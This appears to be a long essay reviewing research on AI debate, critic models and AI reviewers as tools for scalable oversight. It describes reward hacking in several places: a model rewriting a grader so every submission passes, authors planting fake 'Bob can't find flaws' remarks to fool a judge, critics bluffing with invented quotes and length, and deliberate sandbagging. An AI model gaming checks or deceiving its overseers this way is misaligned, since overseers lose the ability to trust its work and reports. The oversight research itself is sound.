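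So a critic can be useful to a judge even if it is a copy of the model it criticizes. But these results don't cover the case where a copy seems most likely to fail, which is when it makes the same mistake as the author. The researchers assigned sides, so one copy always argued for the correct answer, even when the model would have given the wrong one. Without assigned sides, two copies that gave the same wrong answer would have nothing to debate.

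For any claim that is either true or false, a developer can tell one copy of a model to defend it and another to attack it, without knowing which is right. Suppose a model recommends a drug dose based on an outdated limit. A copy told to attack the recommendation will have reason to look for problems, and may recall that the limit has changed. If the new limit was never in its training data, the copy can only make unfounded objections.

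Assigning the critic an answer to defend helps less with open questions. If the right dose is 200 milligrams, but the author says 400 and the critic must defend 600, the judge will never hear the right answer. The QuALITY experiments avoided this problem because one of the two answers debated was always right.

Shared false beliefs might even reverse the results. Carro and several of the same colleagues reported in 2025 that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they already believe. The facts behind the true claims in the 2026 experiment were probably in Claude's training data, so the copy defending the false claim was most likely arguing against its own knowledge. Carro and colleagues also required each copy to keep its own position throughout, because they worried that models trained to be truthful would drift towards agreement. These conditions put the copy defending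 the false claim at a disadvantage. If both copies believed the false claim, the one defending the truth would be at a disadvantage instead.

To measure this, an experimenter could first ask the model each question without assigning it a side, then report the judges' accuracy separately for the questions the model gets wrong, since those are the ones for which people need a critic.

### A single AI critic

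People can also use an AI critic without staging a debate. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to point out flaws in summaries of short texts. Evaluators who could read the model's criticisms found about 50 per cent more flaws than evaluators working alone. Some of the summaries came from the models themselves, so the critic could be useful without being a different model. The evaluators also had the original text, which let them check whether a criticism was fair.

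A critic that finds more real problems usually also reports more false ones. Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, studied this trade-off in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They asked contractors to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had just found it. They trained a version of GPT-4 on examples like these to criticise code. The critic caught more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review code, but it also reported more bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer false ones.

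McAleese and colleagues could also adjust how thorough the critic was. A longer list of complaints covers more of the real bugs but also includes more false complaints. The best setting depends on how much effort it takes to check a complaint.

The inserted bugs provided a clear standard because the contractor knew what was wrong with the code. But like the planted errors in Song's experiment, they were not the model's own mistakes.

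### AI reviewers in an investigation

In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of an attack in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and about 1.2 million file fragments on a message board. METR's small team could not read all this, so it gave much of the analysis to AI agents and spent roughly $400,000 running them.

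METR called these agents "often-unreliable" and warned that they might have made errors nobody had caught, and that their biases had probably influenced its impressions. It also said that its methods would not have withstood deliberate deception by the agents. One of the reviewers, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, often "uncritically" adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

That last failure resembles one seen in group discussions, where models adopt answers they have just read. The transcripts included the agents' private reasoning, so GPT-5.6 Sol saw each action together with the agent's own justification for it. The model also came from the same company as the agents it was reviewing. Either fact might explain why it was too trusting, but METR's observation isn't enough to determine which. Researchers could test this by giving the same transcripts to reviewers from several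 companies, with and without the private reasoning.

Hall and Thompson tested five AI models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, as reviewers of transcripts in which METR's staff had labelled misbehaviour by hand. With the threshold set so that 5 per cent of innocent transcripts raised an alarm, the best reviewers caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a good score) and about 80 per cent of the sandbagging (a model hiding what it can do). Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts.

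In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 had to write a program to solve a contest problem. It found that it shared a software library with the grading program, and edited a function in that library so that every submission passed. Its written reasoning explained the plan. All the reviewers recognised this as cheating. The standard is easy to apply here because rewriting the grader clearly doesn't solve the problem.

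Even a 5 per cent false-alarm rate creates a lot of extra reading when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 100 transcripts in 10,000 contain sandbagging. A reviewer that catches 80 per cent of them will flag 80, along with 5 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 495. Somebody then has to read 575 transcripts to find the 80, and will still miss 20. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not good enough when it is essential to catch almost every case.

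They think the same reviewers are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. If we know a reviewer's error rates, we can work backwards from the share of transcripts it flags:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (0.0575 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 1 per cent, which is correct even though most of the alarms were false. But the estimate is sensitive to the error rates. If the reviewer actually raised false alarms on 5.5 per cent of innocent transcripts and the formula still assumed 5 per cent, it would give about 1.7 per cent.

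People therefore have to keep labelling some transcripts themselves to measure the error rates, and those transcripts have to resemble the ones under review. Most of the sandbagging in METR's collection came from models told to sabotage a task, and the instructions were then edited out of the transcripts. A model that hid its abilities without being told to might leave fewer traces. METR also needed GPT-5.6 Sol to report faithfully on another model from the same company, and Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether models do this.

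## Debates judged by weaker AI models

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a less capable AI model as the judge. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and her colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from models but only 507 from people. A model can also judge the same debate again under different instructions, with no memory of its first verdict. Some developers already train models on ratings from other models, so they use AI judges in practice and not only as substitutes for people in experiments.

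It is less clear what an AI judge's verdicts tell us about people. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, ordinary AI judges were right 69.8 per cent of the time, almost the same as people (70.1 per cent), and AI judges that played human-like characters reached 78.5 per cent. But judges with the same average accuracy can make different mistakes, and a dishonest debater will look for them. An experiment with AI judges can therefore show how a judge of known ability uses criticism, but not that people would use it the same way.

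### When the judge can see everything

In the reading experiments, the judge's only handicap was that she hadn't read the story. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested other handicaps by using judges that were weaker models than the debaters and adding questions about mathematics, coding, logic and images. They also had each judge answer the questions without help.

Debate beat consultancy. It also beat the unaided judge when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but its advantage was inconsistent when the judge could see all the evidence. The comparison with the unaided judge matters more for anyone deciding whether to use debate, since consultancy is a weak baseline.

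### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues returned to this harder setting in May 2026. One copy of a model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a problem, and another copy, the critic, read it and decided whether to agree. A weaker model from the same family then judged whether the solution was correct. This judge saw the full problem and solution, so the critic could offer a better understanding of them but no hidden evidence.

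Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming contest problems from CodeContests+, where a solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. They also used 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and produce the missing grid exactly. Working alone, the debaters solved 61 to 74 per cent of the problems and the judges 13 to 65 per cent.

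Because most solutions were right, a judge could score well by accepting everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore measured verdicts by macro-F1. For each of the two possible verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculated

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

and then averaged the two. If 60 solutions in 100 are right and the judge accepts all of them, its accuracy is 60 per cent. Its F1 is 0.75 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.375. A judge that rejects 20 of the 40 wrong solutions and 10 of the 60 right ones has an accuracy of 70 per cent and a macro-F1 of 0.67.

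Debate improved on consultancy in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. The gain was 14.0 points (hundredths of macro-F1) for Google's Gemini models, 15.7 for Anthropic's Opus models and 14.0 for the larger Qwen models. The Qwen gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The other two pairings, the smaller Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss models, showed no clear gain, though Elasky and colleagues estimate that they would probably have missed an effect smaller than three to five points in these pairings.

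The consultants in this experiment defended their own solutions, so debate's advantage did not come merely from consultants having to argue for false answers. Extra advice does not explain the advantage either, because when two consultants separately solved each programming problem and defended their answers, the larger Qwen judge did about as well as with one consultant and the smaller one did worse.

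*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added three collections of hard mathematics problems. The table gives macro-F1 for all eight combinations. In model names, a number followed by "B" is the model's size in billions of weights, and other numbers indicate the version.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Solution and first criticism | Full debate |
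|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen 122B, 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss 120B, 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen 35B, 4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen 122B, 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss 120B, 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
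| Mathematics | Qwen 35B, 4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight as successes, including gpt-oss on mathematics. But in mathematics, every judge did worse with consultancy than with the solution alone. Compared with the solution alone, debate did not improve gpt-oss's score and lowered the smaller Qwen pair's by five points. The gains in logic, and in code for the larger Qwen models, hold against both consultancy and the solution alone.

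A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 favours judges who accept and reject about equally often. The objection has some merit, because if half the solutions are right, a judge who guesses at random will score 0.50 by accepting half of them and about 0.40 by accepting nine in ten. But plain accuracy also rose, by 10.8 points for Gemini, 10.9 for Opus and 7.6 for the larger Qwen models in code.

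The same commenter thought the arrangement sounded more like an elaborate way of marking answers than like adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it wasn't adversarial, since the critic could side with the proposer and no training rewarded either of them for winning. The critic had a different task from the proposer and started from a finished solution, but its weights and incentives were not independent of the proposer's.

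### When the critic knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues looked for what separated the successful pairings from the others. They first considered that models usually find it easier to check a solution than to produce one. The debaters solved 60 to 74 per cent of problems but judged solutions correctly 76 to 91 per cent of the time. However, all five of the original pairings showed this gap, including the two where debate failed. The judge also only has to check the solution, so the gap doesn't necessarily give the critic an advantage over the judge.

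The successful pairings differed from the others in how well the critic did compared with the judge. Elasky and colleagues treated the critic's decision to agree or disagree as a verdict, and compared the critic's score with that of a judge given only the solution. The critic scored higher in the three successful pairings. It was only 0.7 points ahead in the smaller Qwen pairing and slightly behind in the gpt-oss pairing.

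A stronger judge, with the same number of weights as the debaters, also evaluated the larger Qwen debates on code. Its macro-F1 after consultancy was 0.805, compared with 0.692 for the original judge. After debate, the stronger judge scored 0.837 and the original 0.833, so debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. This is better evidence than the comparison between pairings, because the debaters' speeches were the same and only the judge changed.

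### Verifying a criticism and trusting it

The second condition concerns how the judge handles a criticism. The judge can check whether the criticism is correct, or accept or dismiss it without checking. The first version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* gives an example of each.

In one programming problem, the solver has to build a tree, a branching diagram that starts from a single point. Each point has a count, which includes itself and everything below it, and the counts must add up to a given number, s. With n points, the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, reached by attaching all the other points directly to the first. The proposer's program rejected a request only if s was less than n. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample cases supplied with the problem, found no fault and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge rederived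 it, tried three points with a total of 3, saw that the total must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

In the other example, a gpt-oss critic found that a program gave the wrong output when its input, n, was 0. The judge drew up a table of checks that listed a special rule for n = 0, but the program had no such rule and would have printed 4. The judge rejected the criticism with high confidence, though reading the code would have been enough to confirm it.

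To see how common this was, Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. In the three successful pairings, the judge had done so in 91 to 100 per cent of verdicts after debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82 per cent of verdicts after consultancy and 31 per cent after debate. For the smaller Qwen judge, the figures were 67 per cent after consultancy and 53 per cent after debate. Having a critic present seems to have made these two judges less careful.

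The successful judges may have copied the critic's opinion rather than checked its claims. Their macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, as would be expected if they were copying. In the later version of the post, the larger Qwen judge's recall (roughly, the share of solutions it labelled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop must come from problem difficulty, since a good critic gets the harder problems wrong. But Elasky and colleagues now think the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time, despite instructions to check the solution for themselves. A model can write out a verification without relying on it, as the invented rule for n = 0 shows.

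So the first condition has better support than the second. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show whether a judge that checks carefully would benefit from a critic no better than itself. Elasky and colleagues stress that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and that the critic's lead over the judge is hard to separate from the models' general ability. Each judge also came from the same family as its critic. A second commenter suggested that this similarity might help the judge follow the argument but leave both models with the same blind spots. Elasky and colleagues planned to test judges from other families.

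### Why one criticism was nearly enough

In the three successful pairings of the original study, the judge's verdict after reading only the solution and the critic's first statement matched its verdict after reading the whole debate 94 to 99 per cent of the time. In the tree problem, this is because once the critic has named an input on which the program fails, the proposer can say nothing useful, and a judge who has traced that input doesn't need a reply.

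Rebuttals might matter more if they had to narrow the dispute. In the mathematical protocols, a debater must commit to a smaller claim each turn, until the judge can check what is left. Free-form debate has no such requirement, so a second speech may only repeat the first at greater length. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study the limits of this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

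These results also concern verdicts on finished work. During training, the prospect of a reply may discourage a critic from making weak objections. Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that additional rounds helped more when the judge was weaker.

### Widening the gap

A critic has to know more than the judge to be of use, but oversight becomes harder as the gap between them grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the formula gives it an expected score of

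1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games in eleven. Engels and colleagues rated models as overseers and as the systems under oversight in four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a simulated conflict.

Engels and colleagues found that the judge in a debate did better as its general ability rose, while the debaters' success stayed level as they became more capable. This is expected when the debaters are equally capable, because a better liar also faces a better opponent. They see the result as a hopeful sign for judges who face very persuasive models. However, their questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, so a more capable judge may simply have known more of the answers.

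They also considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a still stronger one. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest success rate of the four games for a given gap in ratings, but success in all four fell as the system under oversight became stronger. The experiment also assumed that both debaters would really oppose each other. Two copies of a capable model might not, and the judge would then lose the protection that an opposing debater provides.

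### Letting the models settle it themselves

If the judge is too weak to decide a dispute, the models could try to resolve it first. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows this idea from human mediation. Two models from different companies answer a question separately. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the specific premise, step or sub-question they disagree on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The exchange ends when they agree or after five turns. A weaker model then reads it and gives its own answer.

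Jiang and colleagues compared cooperation between models with debates in which each model had to defend its first answer throughout. They used 620 expert-level questions, mostly scientific, and two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. On average, the judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time after cooperation and 49.2 per cent after debate, a difference of 12.9 percentage points. Cooperation did better in ten of the twelve combinations of questions, models and judge. Its advantage was 21.3 points with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but only 4.3 points with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

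Jiang and colleagues kept only questions on which exactly one of the two models was right. Guessing between the two answers would be right half the time, and on average the judges did no better after reading the debates. When the models argued separately, without reading each other's arguments, the judges were right 57.0 per cent of the time. Cooperation beat this independent advice by 5.1 points, so more than half of its 12.9-point lead over debate came from debate's poor results. With GPT-4o and Claude, judges did better with independent advice (59.3 per cent) than with cooperation (56.5 per cent).

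When the models cooperated, they ended in agreement on at least 96 per cent of the questions in every set, and the judge adopted the agreed answer at least 99.5 per cent of the time, so the judge had little to decide. The experiment therefore compares a weak model's choice between two arguments with an answer that two stronger models reached together. Always taking the answer of the better model in each pair would have been right 64.6 per cent of the time, slightly more often than cooperation, but a judge would have to know which model was better.

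The mathematics that Jiang and colleagues give for their method makes this clear. Let q be the chance that the judge picks the right side when the models still disagree. After a debate, they always disagree, so the judge's accuracy is about q. After cooperation, it is about

P(both right) + P(still disagree) × q

If q is the same in both cases, cooperation does better whenever the share of agreements that are right is greater than q. For a judge with no ability in the subject, q is one half, so cooperation does better if the models agree on the right answer more often than on the wrong one.

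Whether debating models correct errors depends on how they change their minds. GPT-4o switched to the other model's answer in about 86 per cent of moves that it began with a right answer and about 87 per cent of those that it began with a wrong one. It was deferring to the other model, much as models do in group discussions, rather than weighing the arguments. Kimi did better, giving up right answers in 27 per cent of such moves and wrong ones in 48 per cent. The models' stated confidence did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Jiang and colleagues scored it by its squared distance from the truth, counting "high" as 0.75. GLM averaged about 0.07 when it ended a turn with the right answer and 0.54 when it ended with the wrong one, almost exactly what it would have scored by saying "high" every time.

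Cooperation also lost its advantage with more capable judges. In the tests with GPT-4o and Claude, it was 6.3 points ahead of debate with the weakest judges but about three points behind with the stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models argue honestly. They say, correctly, that a dishonest model would be a problem for either method, but debate at least gives the opposing model a reason to expose it. Cooperation needs models that already aim for the right answer, and scalable oversight is supposed to help find out whether they do.

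The comparison is fair in that both methods used the same questions, models and judges, but it only shows which kind of transcript is safer to give a judge who cannot follow the subject. If the models are honest, a transcript in which they have already agreed seems safer.

### What the judge has to be able to check

A judge that can't reliably check a criticism may be right to trust it. If a critic objects to 80 of 100 wrong solutions and 20 of 100 right ones, a judge that always follows the critic gives 160 correct verdicts out of 200. A judge that checks every objection gives 170 if it assesses 90 per cent of them correctly, but only 140 if it assesses 60 per cent correctly. In this example, checking is better than following the critic only if the judge assesses more than 80 per cent of the objections correctly.

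The larger Qwen judge was originally instructed to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example before ruling. Elasky and colleagues examined programming problems on which it had overruled two debaters who were both right, and found that it tended to invent counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes. Removing those instructions raised its macro-F1 after consultancy from 0.692 to 0.774.

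*Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes an experiment in which an honest debater and a dishonest one argue about an invented subject before a smaller judge model that knows less about it than they do. Partial checking could do harm if, for example, the dishonest debater filled its argument with true statements that the judge can confirm and made its false claim about something the judge can't check.

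Checking also requires a standard that connects the criticism to the verdict. For a program, one failing input is enough to show that it is wrong. In early trials on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense. Because the judge ruled only on the final answer, a critic could prove that a step was wrong without giving the judge a reason to reject the solution. The researchers suggest a marking scheme that gives credit for separate steps, so that each objection is relevant to something the judge has to decide.

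The standard of truth may itself be wrong. Elasky and colleagues abandoned several sets of problems because the answer keys were unreliable, and in one set of programming tasks the debates exposed tests that did not match the written instructions. A judge would have needed to understand the instructions to spot the mismatch, because the test results alone would not have revealed it.

A better critic is therefore useful as a check only if the judge knows what would make an answer wrong, sees why the critic's claim would show that the answer is wrong, and can test the claim more reliably than it could guess whether the critic is right. The judge doesn't have to be able to find the flaw itself. In the tree problem, the judge missed the minimum total until the critic mentioned it, but could derive it afterwards.

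Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for this before using debate, on a small set of problems with known answers. The test involves comparing the critic's verdicts with the judge's and reading how the judge responds to criticism. A developer could also add plausible but false objections. If the judge accepts them, it is trusting the critic, and a more capable critic will improve the judge's verdicts only while that critic has no reason to mislead it.

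## Training models by debate

Training can reward a critic for misleading the judge, because it reinforces whatever wins the verdict. A judge's mistake in a single debate produces one wrong verdict, but a model in training faces the same judge repeatedly, and each mistake in the model's favour makes the behaviour that led to it more common.

Judge hacking is a form of reward hacking in which a model learns through training to exploit a judge's errors. Suppose a judge accepts 10 per cent of ordinary wrong answers, but 60 per cent of wrong answers that end with a note claiming that an expert has checked them. At first the model rarely writes such a note, so the judge looks reliable. But answers with the note earn rewards more often, so after enough training nearly every answer may have one. The same judge would then accept most wrong answers.

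In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues found that learning to persuade a judge carried over to new problems more readily than learning mathematics did. They suggest that this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, whereas a mathematical skill helps only with certain problems. A model can also be misled by its own answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) argues that a model's judgment of a given answer is a poor guide to whether the answer is right, so training a model on its own judgments makes its answers more persuasive but not more accurate.

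A critic with an opposing reward might expose these tricks, but it might also learn tricks of its own.

### Early training experiments

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 2 to argue with verified quotations about stories the judge hadn't read. Neither debater saw the other's argument. The researchers also trained the judge on the right answers, and its accuracy rose from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent. Stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate, so the improvement may have come mainly from the judge's training.

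Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, kept the judge fixed while they trained a small Llama model to debate the same kind of question. As the debaters improved, the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Training consultants brought no such improvement. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the consultants tended to quote less and repeat themselves. The consultants also seem to have learned more of one judge's quirks than the debaters did, because their success with that judge predicted their success with another much less well.

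Replying to an opponent apparently made little difference. The judge was right 77 per cent of the time after a debate and 75 per cent after reading two consultants who argued separately for the two answers. The experimenters also assigned the models their answers, so the training taught them to defend an answer but not to find one.

### A model trained against its own criticism

In a study published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems. The model plays both the author, which the researchers call the generator, and the critic. The author writes a solution, the critic responds, and a smaller Gemini model judges whether the author's final answer is correct. The judge gives eight separate verdicts. The author's reward, r, is the fraction in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r, so if six verdicts favour the author, it receives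 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Training adjusts the weights that both roles share but never changes the judge.

The problems resemble those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. Working alone, the judge solves 66.7 per cent of the problems set aside for testing. The author starts slightly below that level and soon exceeds it. In debate training, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers only to measure the results, because a developer who had an answer key would not need a judge. For comparison, they also trained the same model on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and on the answer key without a judge.

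They measured the quality of the judge's verdicts by the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong ones it rejects, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts, and FN the number of right ones it rejects. The MCC is 1 if every verdict is correct and 0 if the verdicts have no connection with the truth.

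Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The MCC is 0.63. If the author then becomes more persuasive but no better at mathematics, the judge might accept 69 of the right solutions and 25 of the wrong ones. The author's average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.94, while the MCC falls to 0.29. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking.

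### What happened without a critic

When the model trained on the judge's verdicts alone, its reward kept rising but its accuracy peaked and then fell. The author learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic. By 30 per cent of the way through training, these appeared in about 90 per cent of its solutions, and later in nearly all of them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

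In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, one at a time, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. The author assumed that letter 9 would arrive next and be typed first, so it counted only which of the first seven letters could remain and answered 2⁷, or 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the others have been typed. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, which makes 704 orders in all. The author's solution included the remark "Bob can't find flaws". Bob was the critic's name, but this version of the training had no critic. The judge repeated the faulty reasoning step by step and accepted the answer.

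### The gain from debate

With a critic, the judge's MCC went much longer without declining. One problem asked for the smallest value of an expression involving three positive numbers. The author calculated a limit and assumed that the expression could reach it. In fewer than 100 words, the critic pointed out that no three positive numbers give that value, because the relevant equation has only one real root there. The judge could check this objection without working out the correct minimum, and it ruled against the author.

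Accuracy on the test problems peaked at 72.6 per cent without a critic, 74.7 per cent with debate and 77.3 per cent with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that debate recovered about 45 per cent of the gap:

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 = 0.45

This percentage is less certain than it looks because the researchers combined three runs without a critic and four with one, but trained on the answer key only once. If that run's true peak were 75.85 per cent, the lower end of their estimate, debate would have recovered about 66 per cent of the gap. They put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87 per cent, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

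Kenton and colleagues care more about what happened after accuracy peaked than about the two-point gain. Accuracy stayed high with debate but declined without a critic. The two-point gain compares each method at its peak, which nobody can identify without an answer key. A developer training a model to summarise long documents would see only the reward, which keeps rising as the summaries get worse. If accuracy levels off instead of falling, the developer can stop training at almost any point after that. In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues add that a model rewarded for cheating in training may learn to cheat more generally, beyond the task it was trained on.

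Some of this stability may come from slower training, which could simply have delayed hacking. The researchers used a learning rate four times lower for debate, to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the author's solutions. Slower training doesn't obviously explain the higher peak, though, and when the researchers paired authors with critics from different stages of training, neither role was clearly improving after about 40 per cent of the run. Training the author alone at the same slow rate would show how much the critic contributed.

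### One model in both roles

The author and critic were independent only in their incentives and private reasoning. The study therefore shows that a critic can make training more reliable without being a different model, at least on these problems.

It also shows that the reward mattered more than the instructions. The usual prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker", who confirms correct solutions and never misleads the judge. Another version asked for the strongest evidence against the solution. If the critic found no mistake, it was to point out the part that most needed checking rather than call the solution correct. Both critics ended up behaving the same way. They often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because a critic that confirms a correct solution gives up reward. They exposed real gaps in the reasoning, but also quibbled about matters such as whether a problem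 meant real or complex numbers.

Kenton and colleagues compare their ideal critic to a defence attorney, who argues a case regardless of the client's guilt, though a prosecutor might be a closer comparison because the critic attacks the author's solution. Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, because after training developers would keep only the author's first answer and discard the rest of the debate.

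The researchers also told the author to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and give a convincing wrong answer. At first it did so clumsily, once writing that it "was supposed to give a wrong answer". But wrong answers lost too often, and training brought its accuracy back to roughly the usual peak, with or without a critic. When the researchers told both the author and the critic to mislead and used a weaker judge, the author still learned to solve the problems, but the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors that the judge accepted.

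These runs show that training can override an instruction. They are a mild test, as the researchers say, because a model that had acquired its own goal might not abandon it as easily. Two copies of such a model could also collude, and the researchers rely on starting with models that don't collude.

The experiment doesn't test errors that both roles share. Kenton and colleagues report accuracy over all the problems, without separating occasional slips from mistakes that the model makes nearly every time. A copy of the model acting as critic may catch the slips but is likely to miss the consistent mistakes, and training could entrench them. Suppose the model and the judge both rely on an outdated limit for a drug dose. If the author happened to give the new, correct dose, an honest critic would call it dangerous and the judge would agree, so training would discourage the right answer.

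In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept the author fixed and rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly according to the answer key. The critic learned this reasonably well, so the shared weights did not prevent it from recognising many mistakes. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to persuade. The remaining gap of 2.6 points between debate and the answer key could therefore come from the judge as well as from shared errors.

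An experimenter could separate the two by finding problems on which the model gives the same wrong answer in nine attempts out of ten, then comparing a copy of the model with an equally capable critic from another developer on only those problems.

### Winning by length

A mathematics problem has a definite answer, which gives the author, critic and judge a shared standard. But the reward depends on the judge's opinion, and the models learn to exploit any difference between that opinion and the right answer. In early runs without word limits, the judge favoured longer objections. The critic wrote longer and longer ones and soon won on almost every problem, while the author's accuracy collapsed.

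Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised critics that went over, but let them reason privately at any length. They think debate training without such restrictions probably leads to judge hacking by default. Even with the restrictions, the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. A limit of 100 words may also leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle error.

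The researchers knew that long critiques were doing harm because they could compare the author's answers with the answer key. Without an answer key, a developer might not notice the problem, or might set the word limit too high. A word limit also doesn't address undiscovered weaknesses in the judge.

Letting the author reply helped when the judge was weak. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied on bluffs, such as invented quotations and false claims that the author had misread the problem. With a rebuttal, the author was nearly as accurate as it was with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations, but they seem to have turned the judge's attention back to the mathematics.

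Two simpler remedies that did not use a critic failed. When the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, the author learned to exploit the judge even faster. Making the author write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and did not prevent the decline.

### Why other experiments disagree

Another group of researchers ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with a Qwen model as both author and critic and a small Llama model as judge. The author's accuracy rose, but the judge rejected correct solutions increasingly often because the critic had learned to make harsh, spurious objections. When the critic had two turns, it learned to call the solution correct at first and wrong in its final statement, which the author could not answer.

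An author can improve even when the judge rejects most of its work, as long as the critic's attacks succeed more often against wrong solutions than against right ones. For example, if the judge accepts 20 per cent of right solutions and 5 per cent of wrong ones, right solutions earn four times as much reward on average.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the problems. The Qwen model had nearly mastered its easier problems before training and already judged solutions very accurately. They think this led the other researchers to weaken it by restricting its reasoning. Kenton and colleagues' model had room to improve in both roles. Their explanation is plausible, since a critic can seldom win honestly when nearly all the solutions it must attack are correct, but the word limits seem a better one. Without them, Kenton and colleagues saw their own critic dominate the game,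 even with the same models and the same kind of problem.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found in 2026 that training the critic might not be necessary at all. Its researchers imitated training without changing any weights. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, and a weaker judge scored every combination. To imitate an author trained to persuade the judge, the researchers drew several solutions at random and kept the one with the highest score. If n is the number of draws and N the number of solutions, the solution with the i-th lowest score has a probability of

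(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ

of being the one they keep. With ten draws from 50, the judge's favourite has an 18 per cent chance, compared with 2 per cent for a single random draw. The researchers imitated a trained critic in the same way, by favouring the critiques that most lowered the judge's score.

On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy. Adding a critic largely corrected this and also helped with formal mathematical proofs. But a critic that picked its most damaging objections did no better, on average, than one that picked objections at random. Adding a rebuttal helped with programming and grid puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs.

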